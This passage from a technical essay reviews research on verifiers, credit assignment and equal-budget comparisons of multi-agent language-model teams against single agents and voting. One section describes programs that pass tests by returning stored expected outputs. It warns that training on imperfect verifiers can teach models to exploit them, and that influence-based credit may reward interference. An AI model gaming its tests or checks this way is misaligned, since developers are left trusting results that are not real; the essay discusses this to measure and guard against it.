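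Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They can check far more practical work, but only on inputs that somebody thought of. Stroebl and colleagues generated many solutions to short programming tasks, kept those that passed the standard tests, and ran them on a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had a higher share of solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of them, the share was so high that unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of that time. The solutions that failed only the hidden tests were also less readable.

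In the same experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing cost nothing, as long as a wrong program carried some penalty. This is because the tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, and on hard tasks a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. With the verifier in the earlier example, about 70% of accepted answers are right when 20% of attempts are correct, but only 16% are right when 2% of attempts are correct. These experiments date from 2024, and newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but the arithmetic still applies to any task on which the model seldom succeeds and the tests cover little.

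Where nobody can write a test, developers often ask another model. A judge is a language model with instructions to assess an answer, and a reward model is one that people have trained to score answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues took 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B and compared ways of choosing one. Averaged over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the results were:

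| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| First answer, no choice | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| The top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of verifiers | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Most of the ordinary methods gained little from having 100 answers instead of one, and self-verification did worse than taking the first answer. The correct answer was usually among the 100, but the verifiers failed to pick it out. Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, closed most of this gap between having a correct answer and selecting it by combining up to 33 individually unreliable verifiers. Their success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence.

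Weaver estimates how far to trust each verifier with very few known answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let verifier $i$ accept correct answers at rate $a_i$ and wrong ones at rate $b_i$. If two verifiers err independently, they both accept an answer with probability

$$\Pr(\text{both accept}) = \pi a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\, b_i b_j$$

We can measure the left-hand side by counting, and estimate $\pi$ from a small labelled sample, 1% of the data. With enough pairs of verifiers, the equations determine the unknown rates well enough to set the weights. The weakness is again the assumption of independence. Two judges that both favour long answers will often agree, and the method may overestimate their accuracy as a result. Saad-Falcon and colleagues find that each additional verifier helps less, partly because verifiers share biases on hard questions.

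So Weaver avoids dividing credit among the agents that wrote the answers, but when no single check is good enough, a system like this has to do something similar for the verifiers.

### More attempts or more checking

Checking with models can cost more than answering. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal computing budgets. In their accounting, $S$ attempts with $V$ checks each cost

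$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to an attempt. Their trained verifier wrote out its reasoning at about twice the length of a solution. With 32 checks per attempt, each attempt then costs as much as 65 unchecked ones, so four checked attempts use the budget of a vote over 260.

The verifier looked far better than voting at an equal number of attempts, but when the two were compared by total computing, it needed eight times as much to match the vote with Llama 3.1 8B on high-school competition mathematics. It eventually overtook voting, because the vote stopped improving at around 128 attempts, but a 3.8% gain took 128 times the computing. The verifier helped most on hard problems, as one would expect if correct answers to them are rare. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.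 Most of their models are small and now old, so the exact ratios may not carry over, and the result is not evidence against using a unit test that runs in a second.

Checking selectively can solve more problems with fewer checks. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), checking everything took 64 verifier calls and solved 45.0% of a set of mathematics problems. Filtering out some partial solutions beforehand reduced this to 58 calls and solved 47.6%. The full method, which also learned where to use its calls, took 44.8 calls and solved 55.2%. The best frequency for checking a solution in progress also depends on the compute budget. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found frequent checks safer at very low budgets, where abandoning bad starts early helps, while less frequent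 checks became more competitive as the budget grew.

More attempts also stop helping if they share a fixed amount of time. In Nitarach's competition, a smaller model solved 31.0 problems on average with eight attempts per problem but only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time to finish. For the larger model, the competition's hosts found that at least one of 20 attempts was correct on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, six more than the model solved on average by voting over eight attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap to selection and suggests that a good verifier could close part of it, though some of the gap must come from comparing 20 attempts with eight.

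### Locating a fault without computing credit

Even when a task needs several agents, checking each agent's work can replace some credit assignment. Suppose one agent copies the amounts from a pile of invoices, another converts them to euros, and a third adds them up. A program can compare the copied amounts with the total printed on each invoice, recompute the conversions from a table of rates, and repeat the addition. If the amounts pass and the conversions fail, the developer can tell that the second agent is at fault without running the team with an agent missing. Only the second agent then has to try again.

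This works best when each check tests an agent's output against its own input. A check that only tests whether the output is correct can attribute an error to the wrong agent. Suppose the copying agent copies amounts incorrectly in 20% of runs and the first check misses a tenth of those errors, so 2% of all runs continue with wrong amounts. The converting agent makes mistakes in 10% of the runs that start from correct amounts, which is 8% of all runs. If the second check catches both kinds of error equally well, one in five of its rejections comes from a copying error. Checking only the conversion would avoid this misattribution, but it would let the wrong amounts through.

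*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of networks with local checks of this kind, and treats MAKER's vote at each step as a related practical method. The theory covers missing information, which is easier to handle than a wrong message that sounds confident. Anchan and Sen suggest that a check at a handoff should also catch more mistakes than an agent's review of its own work, because a verifier with a fresh context is less likely to share the cause of the mistake. Cognition's experience with its reviewing agent fits this hypothesis, but Anchan and Sen call it plausible but not established. Testing it would require running the same verifier on the same outputs, both at a handoff and as part of an agent's review of its own work.

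A developer can also find the fault in one run without knowing how much each agent contributes to the result. If the checks show that the converting agent failed in 8% of runs, the developer knows where to look first, but not whether a better copying agent would improve the final total more than a better converting agent would. In the team of planner, solver and checker, a plan can pass every test anyone can write for plans and still lead the solver towards a needlessly hard method.

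### Tasks without a cheap or safe check

No program can check whether a market analysis is sound or a game's graphics fit together, and a careful check by a person may take almost as long as producing the work. Voting doesn't help, because two good reports will never match word for word. A model can judge which of ten reports is best, but the quality of the result then depends on the judge, and the evidence on single judges and reward models is not encouraging.

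Repetition also requires attempts that can be discarded with little harm. An agent can't email a customer or transfer money ten times and keep the best result. It can draft ten emails, but the check then has to predict how the customer will react. If the agent succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts will include a correct answer about 1% of the time, so there is usually no correct answer to select. More attempts also can't supply records that the agent isn't allowed to read.

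Checks can also fail because a search over many attempts can turn up a wrong answer that passes. For example, a program that stores the expected outputs of the unit tests and returns them will pass without solving the problem. Such answers can also arise by chance. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is wrong in a way that earns the highest score from a judge. The chance of including such an answer is 1% among ten attempts but 63% among a thousand, and best-of-$N$ selection will then choose it unless a correct answer scores as high. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training on an imperfect verifier may also teach a model to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. They kept a second set of tests out of the selection, which let them measure how many bad programs had passed. A developer who used the same tests to choose the answers and to measure the result would count those programs as correct.

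## The case for dividing credit among agents

When nobody can check a team's work piece by piece, its developer may have only the score of the joint result to train the agents on. Several recent papers argue that this is not enough. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which introduces the training method SHARP, argues that a shared reward treats a planner and its workers as a single unit, which can hide good work. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, add that it can also reward agents that contribute nothing. Their method, CCPO, trains pairs in which a thinker writes out reasoning and a solver gives the answer. In some pairings the solver did better alone, but a shared reward would still reinforce the thinker's behaviour whenever the pair succeeded. Both methods build on difference rewards.

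Yang and colleagues, who proposed replaying a run with one agent missing, find a similar fault in methods that grade individual steps. Counting every step of a successful run as valid gives redundant messages as much credit as useful ones, and counting every step after the first error as invalid penalises agents that try to repair it. The researchers would use Shapley credit for successful runs. In failed runs, they would find the first error, penalise it, and reward attempts at repair.

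### Noise from the other agents

Suppose that each of $n$ agents adds an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$ to the team's score. One agent has two ways of doing its job, and the better one raises the expected score by $\delta$. To find out which is better, the developer compares the average score over $m$ runs of each. A single score has variance $n\sigma^2$, so the difference between the two averages has variance $2n\sigma^2/m$. For $\delta$ to be at least $z$ standard errors,

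$$\delta \geq z\sqrt{\frac{2n\sigma^2}{m}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \geq \frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\, n$$

The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of agents. With $\delta = \sigma/2$ and $z = 2$, the developer needs 32 runs of each option for an agent working alone, 96 for an agent in a team of three, and 3,200 for an agent in a team of a hundred. If the developer could see the agent's own part of the score, 32 runs of each option would be enough in a team of any size.

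In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement learning methods. Their bound on the extra variance in one agent's update grows linearly with the number of agents, and with the square of how much the agents' choices affect the reward.

Even a cleverer algorithm needs many runs if it sees only the joint score. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng consider $n$ agents that each have one right and one wrong action, where the score is the share of agents that chose correctly. Learning every right action takes $n$ bits of information. The score has only $n+1$ possible values, so each run provides at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, and the developer needs at least $n/\log_2(n+1)$ runs. Their theorem extends this bound to nearly optimal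 behaviour. With 100,000 traffic lights and one score a day, learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. If each agent also sees a reward for its own part, the number of runs need only grow with the logarithm of $n$.

Adding agents can make learning harder even when the variance of the team's score is limited. Many language-model teams get a score of only 0 or 1, so the variance can't exceed 0.25 however many agents there are. But suppose a team succeeds only when every agent picks the right one of two options. If all the agents start by guessing, one run in 8 succeeds with three agents and one in 1,024 with ten. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that, in a simple task with two actions per agent, the chance that a single run moves training in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance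 of the update also falls.

These results matter less for small teams. For the pairs that Li and colleagues train, the derivation above only doubles the number of runs. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, used an earlier version of the bar simulation and found that a shared reward worked well with few agents. With 168 agents, it still eventually led to the best possible attendance, but took 5 times as long as difference rewards when only one night counted and more than 30 times as long when all seven did.

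Sharing weights also helps. If all $n$ agents are copies of one model doing the same job, a weight change that improves each copy's work by $\delta$ raises the score by $n\delta$. As the team grows, this effect increases faster than the noise, so the developer needs fewer runs. The advantage shrinks when the copies have different roles, since a change that improves planning may not improve checking.

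### Idle agents

Training on a shared reward can also produce a team in which one agent does nearly all the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and monitors progress, while a second carries out the steps. The agents take turns, and training gives every turn the same credit for the final answer. Zhang and colleagues measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed.

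Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As training went on, the second agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The second agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Design | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Team before training | 75.0% | 50.2% |
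| Team trained on a shared reward (ReMA) | 74.4% | 52.0% |
| Single agent after training | 75.5% | 55.1% |
| Team trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.6% | 58.4% |

The drop on MATH500 is only three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The averages are better evidence that something went wrong, because the team gained less than two points from training and finished three points behind a single agent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the team also scored lower than the single agent, 57.2% to 58.1%, and the new method reached 62.5%.

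Part of the cause was that ReMA's training algorithm divides the learning signal from each run by the number of turns, so a turn in a two-turn success counts twice as much as a turn in a four-turn success. Early in training, runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so the division gave them more weight. Removing it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added credit for influence, averaged over similar messages from different runs, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work when a fresh start would help. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3%, against 45.3% without the influence credit and 47.9% with the division by turns left in. The influence credit therefore contributed to the gain in this system. But influence is different from contribution, because a misleading plan can change the next message as much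 as a good plan does. An agent that earns credit for influence may learn to interfere.

In ReMA, one agent can go idle even though both agents are copies of one model with shared weights. Whether this matters depends on what the idle agent could have added. If the planner can solve the problems alone, the developer can remove the other agent, and a single agent was the better choice on average until Zhang and colleagues changed the training. Their later result suggests that the second agent had something to add, provided that the team still leads when both designs have the same budget.

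### Incentives and ownership

Economists have a different objection to sharing one result. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined teams whose members choose how hard to work, and showed that free-riding gives an outside party a role in setting their pay. For example, suppose that four agents each choose an effort $e$ at a personal cost of $e^2/2$, and the team's output is the sum of their efforts. Additional effort is worth 1 per unit to the team and costs the agent $e$ per unit, so the efficient effort is 1. If the agents divide the output equally, each keeps only a quarter of what it adds. It therefore maximises

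$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(e + E) - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

where $E$ is the others' total effort, and the solution is $e = 0.25$. The team produces 1 instead of 4. After subtracting the cost of effort, each agent is left with about 0.22, when it could have had 0.5 if everyone had worked efficiently.

No other way of dividing the output fixes this if pay depends only on the total and always adds up to it. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof. An agent that reduces its effort from 1 to 0.99 saves about 0.01. Nobody can tell which agent did it, so to deter all four, the rule must cut each agent's pay by at least 0.01, or 0.04 in total. But total pay can fall only as much as output, which has fallen by 0.01.

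The problem can be solved if someone outside the team can keep part of the output. In the example, each agent could receive 0.75 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. An agent that worked less would save at most 0.5 but lose 0.75, so nobody gains by cutting back alone. The outsider keeps 1 when the team meets the target and everything when it doesn't. This scheme is fragile because if the others do nothing, no agent can profitably reach the target alone. Measuring each agent's contribution is a more direct solution. If each agent receives exactly what it added, it chooses an effort of 1, and in this example the payments add up to the output.

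Holmstrom's argument applies to language-model teams whose agents have separate owners or interests. If three companies supply the planner, the solver and the checker and split the customer's fee, each company pays for its own computing but receives only part of the extra revenue from additional computing. Crediting each company for its own contribution would give it a reason to spend more on computing.

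A developer who owns the whole team can avoid the problem by giving every agent the full score. The developer can copy a training reward for each agent, whereas separate owners have to divide a fee. If each agent in the example receives the whole output minus its own cost, it chooses an effort of 1. Its interests then match the team's, but it still has to estimate which of its actions improve the score, and noise from the other agents makes this harder.

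In Wolpert and colleagues' simulation, typical runs of the version where every night counted scored 13.05 after 2,000 weeks with difference rewards, 6.01 with a shared reward, and 3.25 when visitors divided each night's reward equally. Agents with the shared reward were still improving and eventually reached the best result, because more training can solve an estimation problem. With equal division, performance deteriorated over time because the agents were learning to pursue the wrong goal, which more training doesn't correct.

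ReMA's idle agent received the whole reward and wasn't separately penalized for effort, so it wasn't shirking in Holmstrom's sense. Dividing by the number of turns did act somewhat like a penalty for longer runs, though. A developer can create Holmstrom's problem by accident, for instance by splitting one reward equally among four agents while penalizing each in full for its own tokens.

### What credit estimates have to achieve

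Individual credit is worthwhile only if developers can estimate it accurately and the resulting improvement justifies the effort of estimating it. Removing an agent gives a precise estimate only if the rest of the run stays the same. In the noise model above, subtracting the other agents' contributions to the same run leaves only the agent's own contribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the other agents act again in a second run, their randomness doesn't cancel, and the difference between the two scores has variance $n\sigma^2 + (n-1)\sigma^2 = (2n-1)\sigma^2$, nearly twice that of the shared score.

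When one visitor is removed from a simulated bar, the others can stay where they are, but a solver that loses its plan has to write a new answer. Yang and colleagues would freeze the random seeds when they replay a run, but a solver given a different prompt can still write a quite different answer, even with the same seed.

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the team's score without the agent reduces noise if that score is a better baseline than zero. This is a low standard, because common training algorithms already subtract the average score of several runs on the same question. In the invented team of planner, solver and checker, the noise in the planner's update depends mainly on the average square of the number that multiplies the update. If all questions are equally hard, that average is 0.90 for the raw shared score, 0.26 after subtracting the score of one run without the planner,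 and 0.09 after subtracting the team's average score.

By the same theorem, the subtraction doesn't change the planner's update on average, so it can't make free-riding less attractive. The further adjustments that Li and colleagues make to the credit might do so.

COMA's critic avoids the second run, and Kuba and colleagues show that an exact critic removes the noise from other agents. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) object that such methods still extract each agent's signal from the shared reward, so the noise keeps growing with the team. Both claims can be true because a real critic learns from noisy scores and so is not exact. Yang and Liu instead guide each agent with an engineering model of the whole system. This approach works for up to 1,500 agents in cloud scheduling and power supply, but nobody has a comparable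 model of how a plan affects a mathematical proof.

The extra runs needed to assign credit can cancel the savings from better credit. Suppose each agent in a run uses the same amount of compute, and the developer reruns the team once without each member. The $n$ reduced teams have $n-1$ agents each, so together with the full run they use $n$ times as much compute as the full run alone. In the model of noise, perfect credit reduces the number of runs by a factor of $n$, so the developer saves no compute overall. To save compute, the developer needs a method that uses less of it, such as replaying only the part of a run after the missing agent's first turn.

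Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, avoid additional runs by using the record that each run already produces. They penalise an agent by the share of its steps that caused a failure, so an agent that designed five steps, one of which caused a failure, gets a penalty of 0.2. This takes little compute, but an idle agent whose steps never cause a failure gets no penalty.

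Li and colleagues found in their experiments that CCPO often did better than a shared reward, but they note that it also used more computation. A fairer test would give the team with the shared reward the same amount of computation to use on more training runs.

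## Do teams still win when budgets are equal?

The same fairness problem comes up before any training, whenever someone compares a team with a single agent. Five agents that debate for two rounds call the model ten times. If the single agent answers only once, the team may win because its members corrected each other, or simply because it had ten calls. In the 14 pairings from Choi and colleagues mentioned earlier, debate beat a single answer but lost to a vote of five. That vote counted the answers the agents gave before debating, so it needed no model calls beyond those already made for the debate.

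### Which budget to match

*PACE* lists six resources that a comparison can hold equal: thinking tokens (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), all tokens read and written, money, time, the number of independent samples, and the use of tools and verifiers. Matching one usually leaves others unequal.

Take total tokens first. Suppose the prompt has $c$ tokens and an answer has $\ell$, so one independent sample costs $c+\ell$. In a debate, $K$ agents each write an answer in each of $T$ rounds. After the first round, each agent also reads the other $K-1$ agents' latest answers. The debate therefore uses

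$$KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell$$

tokens. Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the same tokens would buy:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

With five agents, two rounds and answers that make up half of each sample, this is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, so the fair comparison is with a vote over 20 samples rather than five. A third round raises the number to 35, or to about 52 if the agents reread every message from earlier rounds.

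The number of samples that matches the same two-round debate depends on how the budget is measured. If only written tokens count, the debate uses as many as 10 samples. If the budget is money and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the debate costs about as much as 13 samples. If the budget is time and enough machines are free, even a vote of 20 samples takes about half as long as the debate, because the samples can all run at once while the debate's second round has to wait for the first.

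The budgets often don't need to match exactly, though. If a vote does at least as well as the team while using no more of the chosen resource, the team has no advantage over the best use of that budget without communication. A comparison can show that a team has an advantage over voting only if the vote gets at least as much of the resource as the team. Otherwise, the team's larger budget might explain its win.

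Theoretical comparisons also need equal budgets. Anchan and Sen discuss a theorem by Tang and colleagues in which a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. In the theorem, several agents attempt every step and a selector picks a correct answer, but the single agent gets only one attempt per step. If an attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the selector is perfect, a team of three completes 50 steps with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%, and the single agent with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But a single agent that made three attempts at each step, with the same selector, would also succeed 95% of the time.

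### An audit of nine studies

*PACE* applies these distinctions to 516 team configurations from nine published studies. On average, the teams scored 3.2 points below a single greedy answer, which a model writes by always picking the most likely next token. They scored 4.2 points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget.

Teams lost even to a single greedy answer, partly because one study whose teams did badly supplies half of those comparisons. When the five studies that include a greedy baseline are weighted equally, teams trail by about 1 point on average. The averages for the greedy and sampled baselines also cover different sets of comparisons, so the 1-point gap between them understates the effect of changing the baseline. Where a study reports both baselines, switching from the greedy answer to the sampled one lowers the team's margin by 3.6 points on average. This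 drop reflects only how much sampling improves a single agent.

Teams beat the greedy answer in 123 of the paired comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 had been too large to explain by chance. Across all 516 configurations, the team beat a fair baseline in 51 and failed to in 356, and the reported resources are not enough to decide the other 109. Of the 51 wins, 32 come from Tran and Kiela's experiments, and half of those 32 had a limit of only 100 thinking tokens.

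The averages describe these nine studies and don't estimate the odds that a given team will win. The studies are not a random sample, and six of them set out to question the value of teams. The deficit is also smaller in the two studies that enforced a shared limit (1.2 points) than in those that only used several samples (5.1 points). I am therefore cautious about treating the audit as evidence that teams do harm.

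In an experiment in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debated each of 250 questions for three rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% and used about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from debate being 6.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead, so debate may not be worse, but a large advantage is unlikely. A mixture of agents, in which further calls read several answers and combine them, scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

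Two further results suggest that the communication did little to raise the score. When the experimenter replaced every message with one about a different question, debate still scored 55.0%. A vote on the first-round answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and scored 0.8 points lower, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela's experiments bear more directly on the case for a single agent than their proof, which does not account for the budget. They gave each design the same limit on thinking tokens and divided a team's limit among its members. The questions, from FRAMES and MuSiQue, required the model to combine several facts. Each pair of figures in the table shows the percentage correct for the single agent, then for debate. Debate was on average the strongest of their five team designs at most limits.

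| Questions and model | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES, Qwen3 30B | 19.1 / 20.4 | 25.2 / 22.8 | 26.3 / 24.0 |
| FRAMES, DeepSeek-R1 70B | 36.5 / 40.0 | 44.8 / 39.7 | 45.6 / 44.4 |
| FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 / 44.5 | 55.1 / 52.7 | 54.7 / 56.4 |
| FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 / 64.9 | 68.0 / 63.8 | 69.2 / 69.7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3 30B | 20.0 / 22.5 | 26.0 / 22.4 | 27.1 / 24.4 |
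| MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 70B | 29.4 / 30.8 | 40.7 / 31.5 | 41.7 / 36.0 |
| MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.3 / 31.8 | 33.1 / 32.8 | 33.8 / 35.4 |
| MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8 / 41.2 | 41.3 / 44.4 | 42.8 / 45.8 |
| **Average** | **29.0 / 37.0** | **41.8 / 38.8** | **42.6 / 42.0** |

Debate leads in every case at 100 tokens. The single agent has the higher average from 500 tokens up, leading by 1.0 point at 500, 3.0 at 1,000, and less than 1 at 5,000 and above. The sequential team, whose agents carry out the steps of a plan in turn, stays about 4 points behind at the larger limits.

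Debate's lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the two Gemini models, where it is about 14 points, compared with about 2 on the two open models. Google treats the limit on Gemini's thinking as a guide, not a hard cap, and the teams appear to have exceeded it by more than single agents did. On MuSiQue with a nominal limit of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 180 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 730 as a debating team. Tran and Kiela also note that 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either design.

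The results behind the averages differ by model. On MuSiQue, the single agent clearly wins with the two open models, but debate wins with Gemini 2.5 Pro at every token limit. Part of the reason may be that Gemini thinks too little as a single agent. When Tran and Kiela prompted it to consider several interpretations before answering, Flash's MuSiQue score at 10,000 tokens rose from 33.8% to 36.9%, passing debate. Pro's rose only from 42.8% to 43.6%, still below debate.

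Systems with the same token limit can also use very different numbers of tokens. On FRAMES with a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen's single agent stopped after about 1,300 on average and scored 26.3%, while a team of four roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The single agent could have used the remaining tokens to make more attempts and vote on the answer. Longer thinking had stopped helping it, and Anchan and Sen show that more samples are then a better use of a large budget, provided that errors shared across samples are rarer than the errors that remain after long thinking. Until someone compares the team with a single agent that votes over several attempts, small leads like this one don't count as wins at an equal budget. The single agent's wins at high limits are more secure because it used fewer tokens to achieve them.

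### Automatic teams against a vote of five

Some frameworks design a team of agents for each task, choosing each agent's role and whose work it reads. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six of these frameworks against self-consistency with five samples and recorded each one's cost in dollars. The table compares self-consistency with whichever framework scored highest using GPT-5. Costs include any search for a good team.

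| Benchmark | Vote of five | Best of six frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (repairing software) | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching documents) | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |

The vote beats the best of the six frameworks on three of the four benchmarks, even though picking the best framework after seeing the results gives the frameworks an advantage. The vote isn't always cheaper than the best framework, but some of the losing frameworks were extremely expensive. On the science questions, MAS-Zero scored 86.8% for $637, while a single GPT-5 answer per question scored 87.1% for $7.

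Mathematics is the main exception. Another framework, MAS-Orchestra, scored 37.6% for $147, which is much better value than MAS-Zero's 38.2%. A fair comparison would be a vote of seven, at about $163. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the DyLAN framework beat the vote on the science questions by 4 points and cost a third less, but this was a single run, and 4 points is seven questions. The reporting also favors the baseline, because Jwalapuram and colleagues give self-consistency's highest score across the runs they made alongside the different frameworks, but average the frameworks' own scores wherever they had several runs.

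They then examined how the teams worked, which I find more convincing than the averages. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and on more than 90% with GPT-5. Giving every agent the same general instructions worked slightly better than assigning them the roles of physicist, chemist and biologist. Another framework, AFlow, runs an expensive search for good designs. Half of the 14 designs it settled on used self-consistency, asking the same question three times and combining the answers.

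An expert-designed team of agents did far better than GPT-5 with self-consistency on one task. Jwalapuram and colleagues generated 588 problems, each with tables of share prices and a list of several investors' trades. The task is to work out on which dates each investor could have reached a profit target, and who got there first or last. GPT-5 with self-consistency scored 57.0% and cost $478, while the team scored 96.5% and cost $555. One agent in the team turns the question into a structured description, others find each investor's trades and prices, and others do the calculations. A Python program runs the investors' calculations in parallel and then compares the dates.

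The team's advantage of nearly 40 points can't come from extra computation alone, since the team cost only 16% more. But the team also had a Python program, which the baseline lacked, and its designers knew in advance how to break up the problem. The comparison doesn't include a single agent with a code tool and the same instructions. The gain also depended on the model. The open model GPT-OSS 120B improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o hardly improved because it kept making mistakes in finding and calculating the figures.

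### Anthropic's research system

The best-known early success for teams was not measured at equal budgets. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans a search, has subagents search the web in parallel, and writes a report from what they find. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic gives no absolute scores, so this could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

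Anthropic's single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On a different test, BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. This correlation doesn't prove that using more tokens improves answers, but Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

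A single agent may have no good way to use four times the budget, which weakens this evidence against teams. In one of Anthropic's examples, a single agent had to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. It searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Four such attempts and a vote would probably fail too, because no attempt would get through the list. A better comparison would be one agent that handles a company at a time, saving the names and clearing its context before the next. It might match the team's answers, but not its speed. Anthropic says that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, and a user who is waiting may care most about time.

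### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence concerns questions with one short answer, where voting is easy. Voting can't combine reports or designs, so for these *PACE* recommends comparing an elaborate team with the smallest one that could do the job. The smaller team produces several independent drafts, then one further call reads them all and writes the final version. If it does as well with the same number of tokens, the elaborate team's rounds of discussion add nothing.

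The differences are also small compared with other sources of variation. When Tran and Kiela had a model reword the MuSiQue questions without changing their meaning, the single agent's score with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. This increase is nearly as large as the average gap between the single agent and debate at that limit. They suspect that models had partly memorised the original wording.

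Most of the papers are preprints, and the strongest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. It isn't clear whether newer models would favor teams or single agents. Kim and colleagues, whose study is in the audit, argue that models benefit less from collaboration as they become more capable. But in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, teams improved on the vote in mathematics mainly with the two strongest models, and in Tran and Kiela's tests, debate did best against the single agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

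*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Both designs planned the same eight electricity systems, with a lower system cost counting as better. For the base year, they reached the same cost in five systems, and the team's plan was slightly more expensive in the other three. The task is more realistic than a quiz, but there is only one pair of runs per system, and similar plan costs don't show whether the single agents and teams used similar amounts of computation.

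Nearly all of these teams were also made up of models not trained to work together, so the results don't rule out an advantage for trained teams, such as the one in which Zhang and colleagues rewarded influence.

### Credit at equal budgets

When budgets are equal, an agent's credit measures how much it adds compared with using its tokens elsewhere in the team. In the invented team of planner, solver and checker, the checker's difference reward is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, but the team without the checker also uses fewer tokens. If the developer uses those tokens for more attempts by the solver, and the planner and solver then reach 0.88, the checker contributes only 0.02 at an equal budget. If they reach 0.92, its contribution is −0.02, and the developer should drop the checker even though its ordinary difference reward is positive.

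If a single agent or a vote does as well as the team on the same budget, a developer can use that instead and avoid having to divide credit among agents. More precise credit estimates wouldn't help much either. If four agents immediately agree on more than 90% of questions, removing any one of them almost never changes the answer, so each agent's difference reward is close to zero.

Even when a team does much better than a single agent, it doesn't always need credit assignment. In the share-price problems, a program can check every intermediate result, as in the invoice example. In Anthropic's research system, by contrast, the subagents look for different things and the orchestrator merges their findings into one report. No program can compute what each subagent should have found, so a developer who wants to know which of ten subagents was worth its tokens has to estimate what each contributed.

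## Which tasks are better split among agents?

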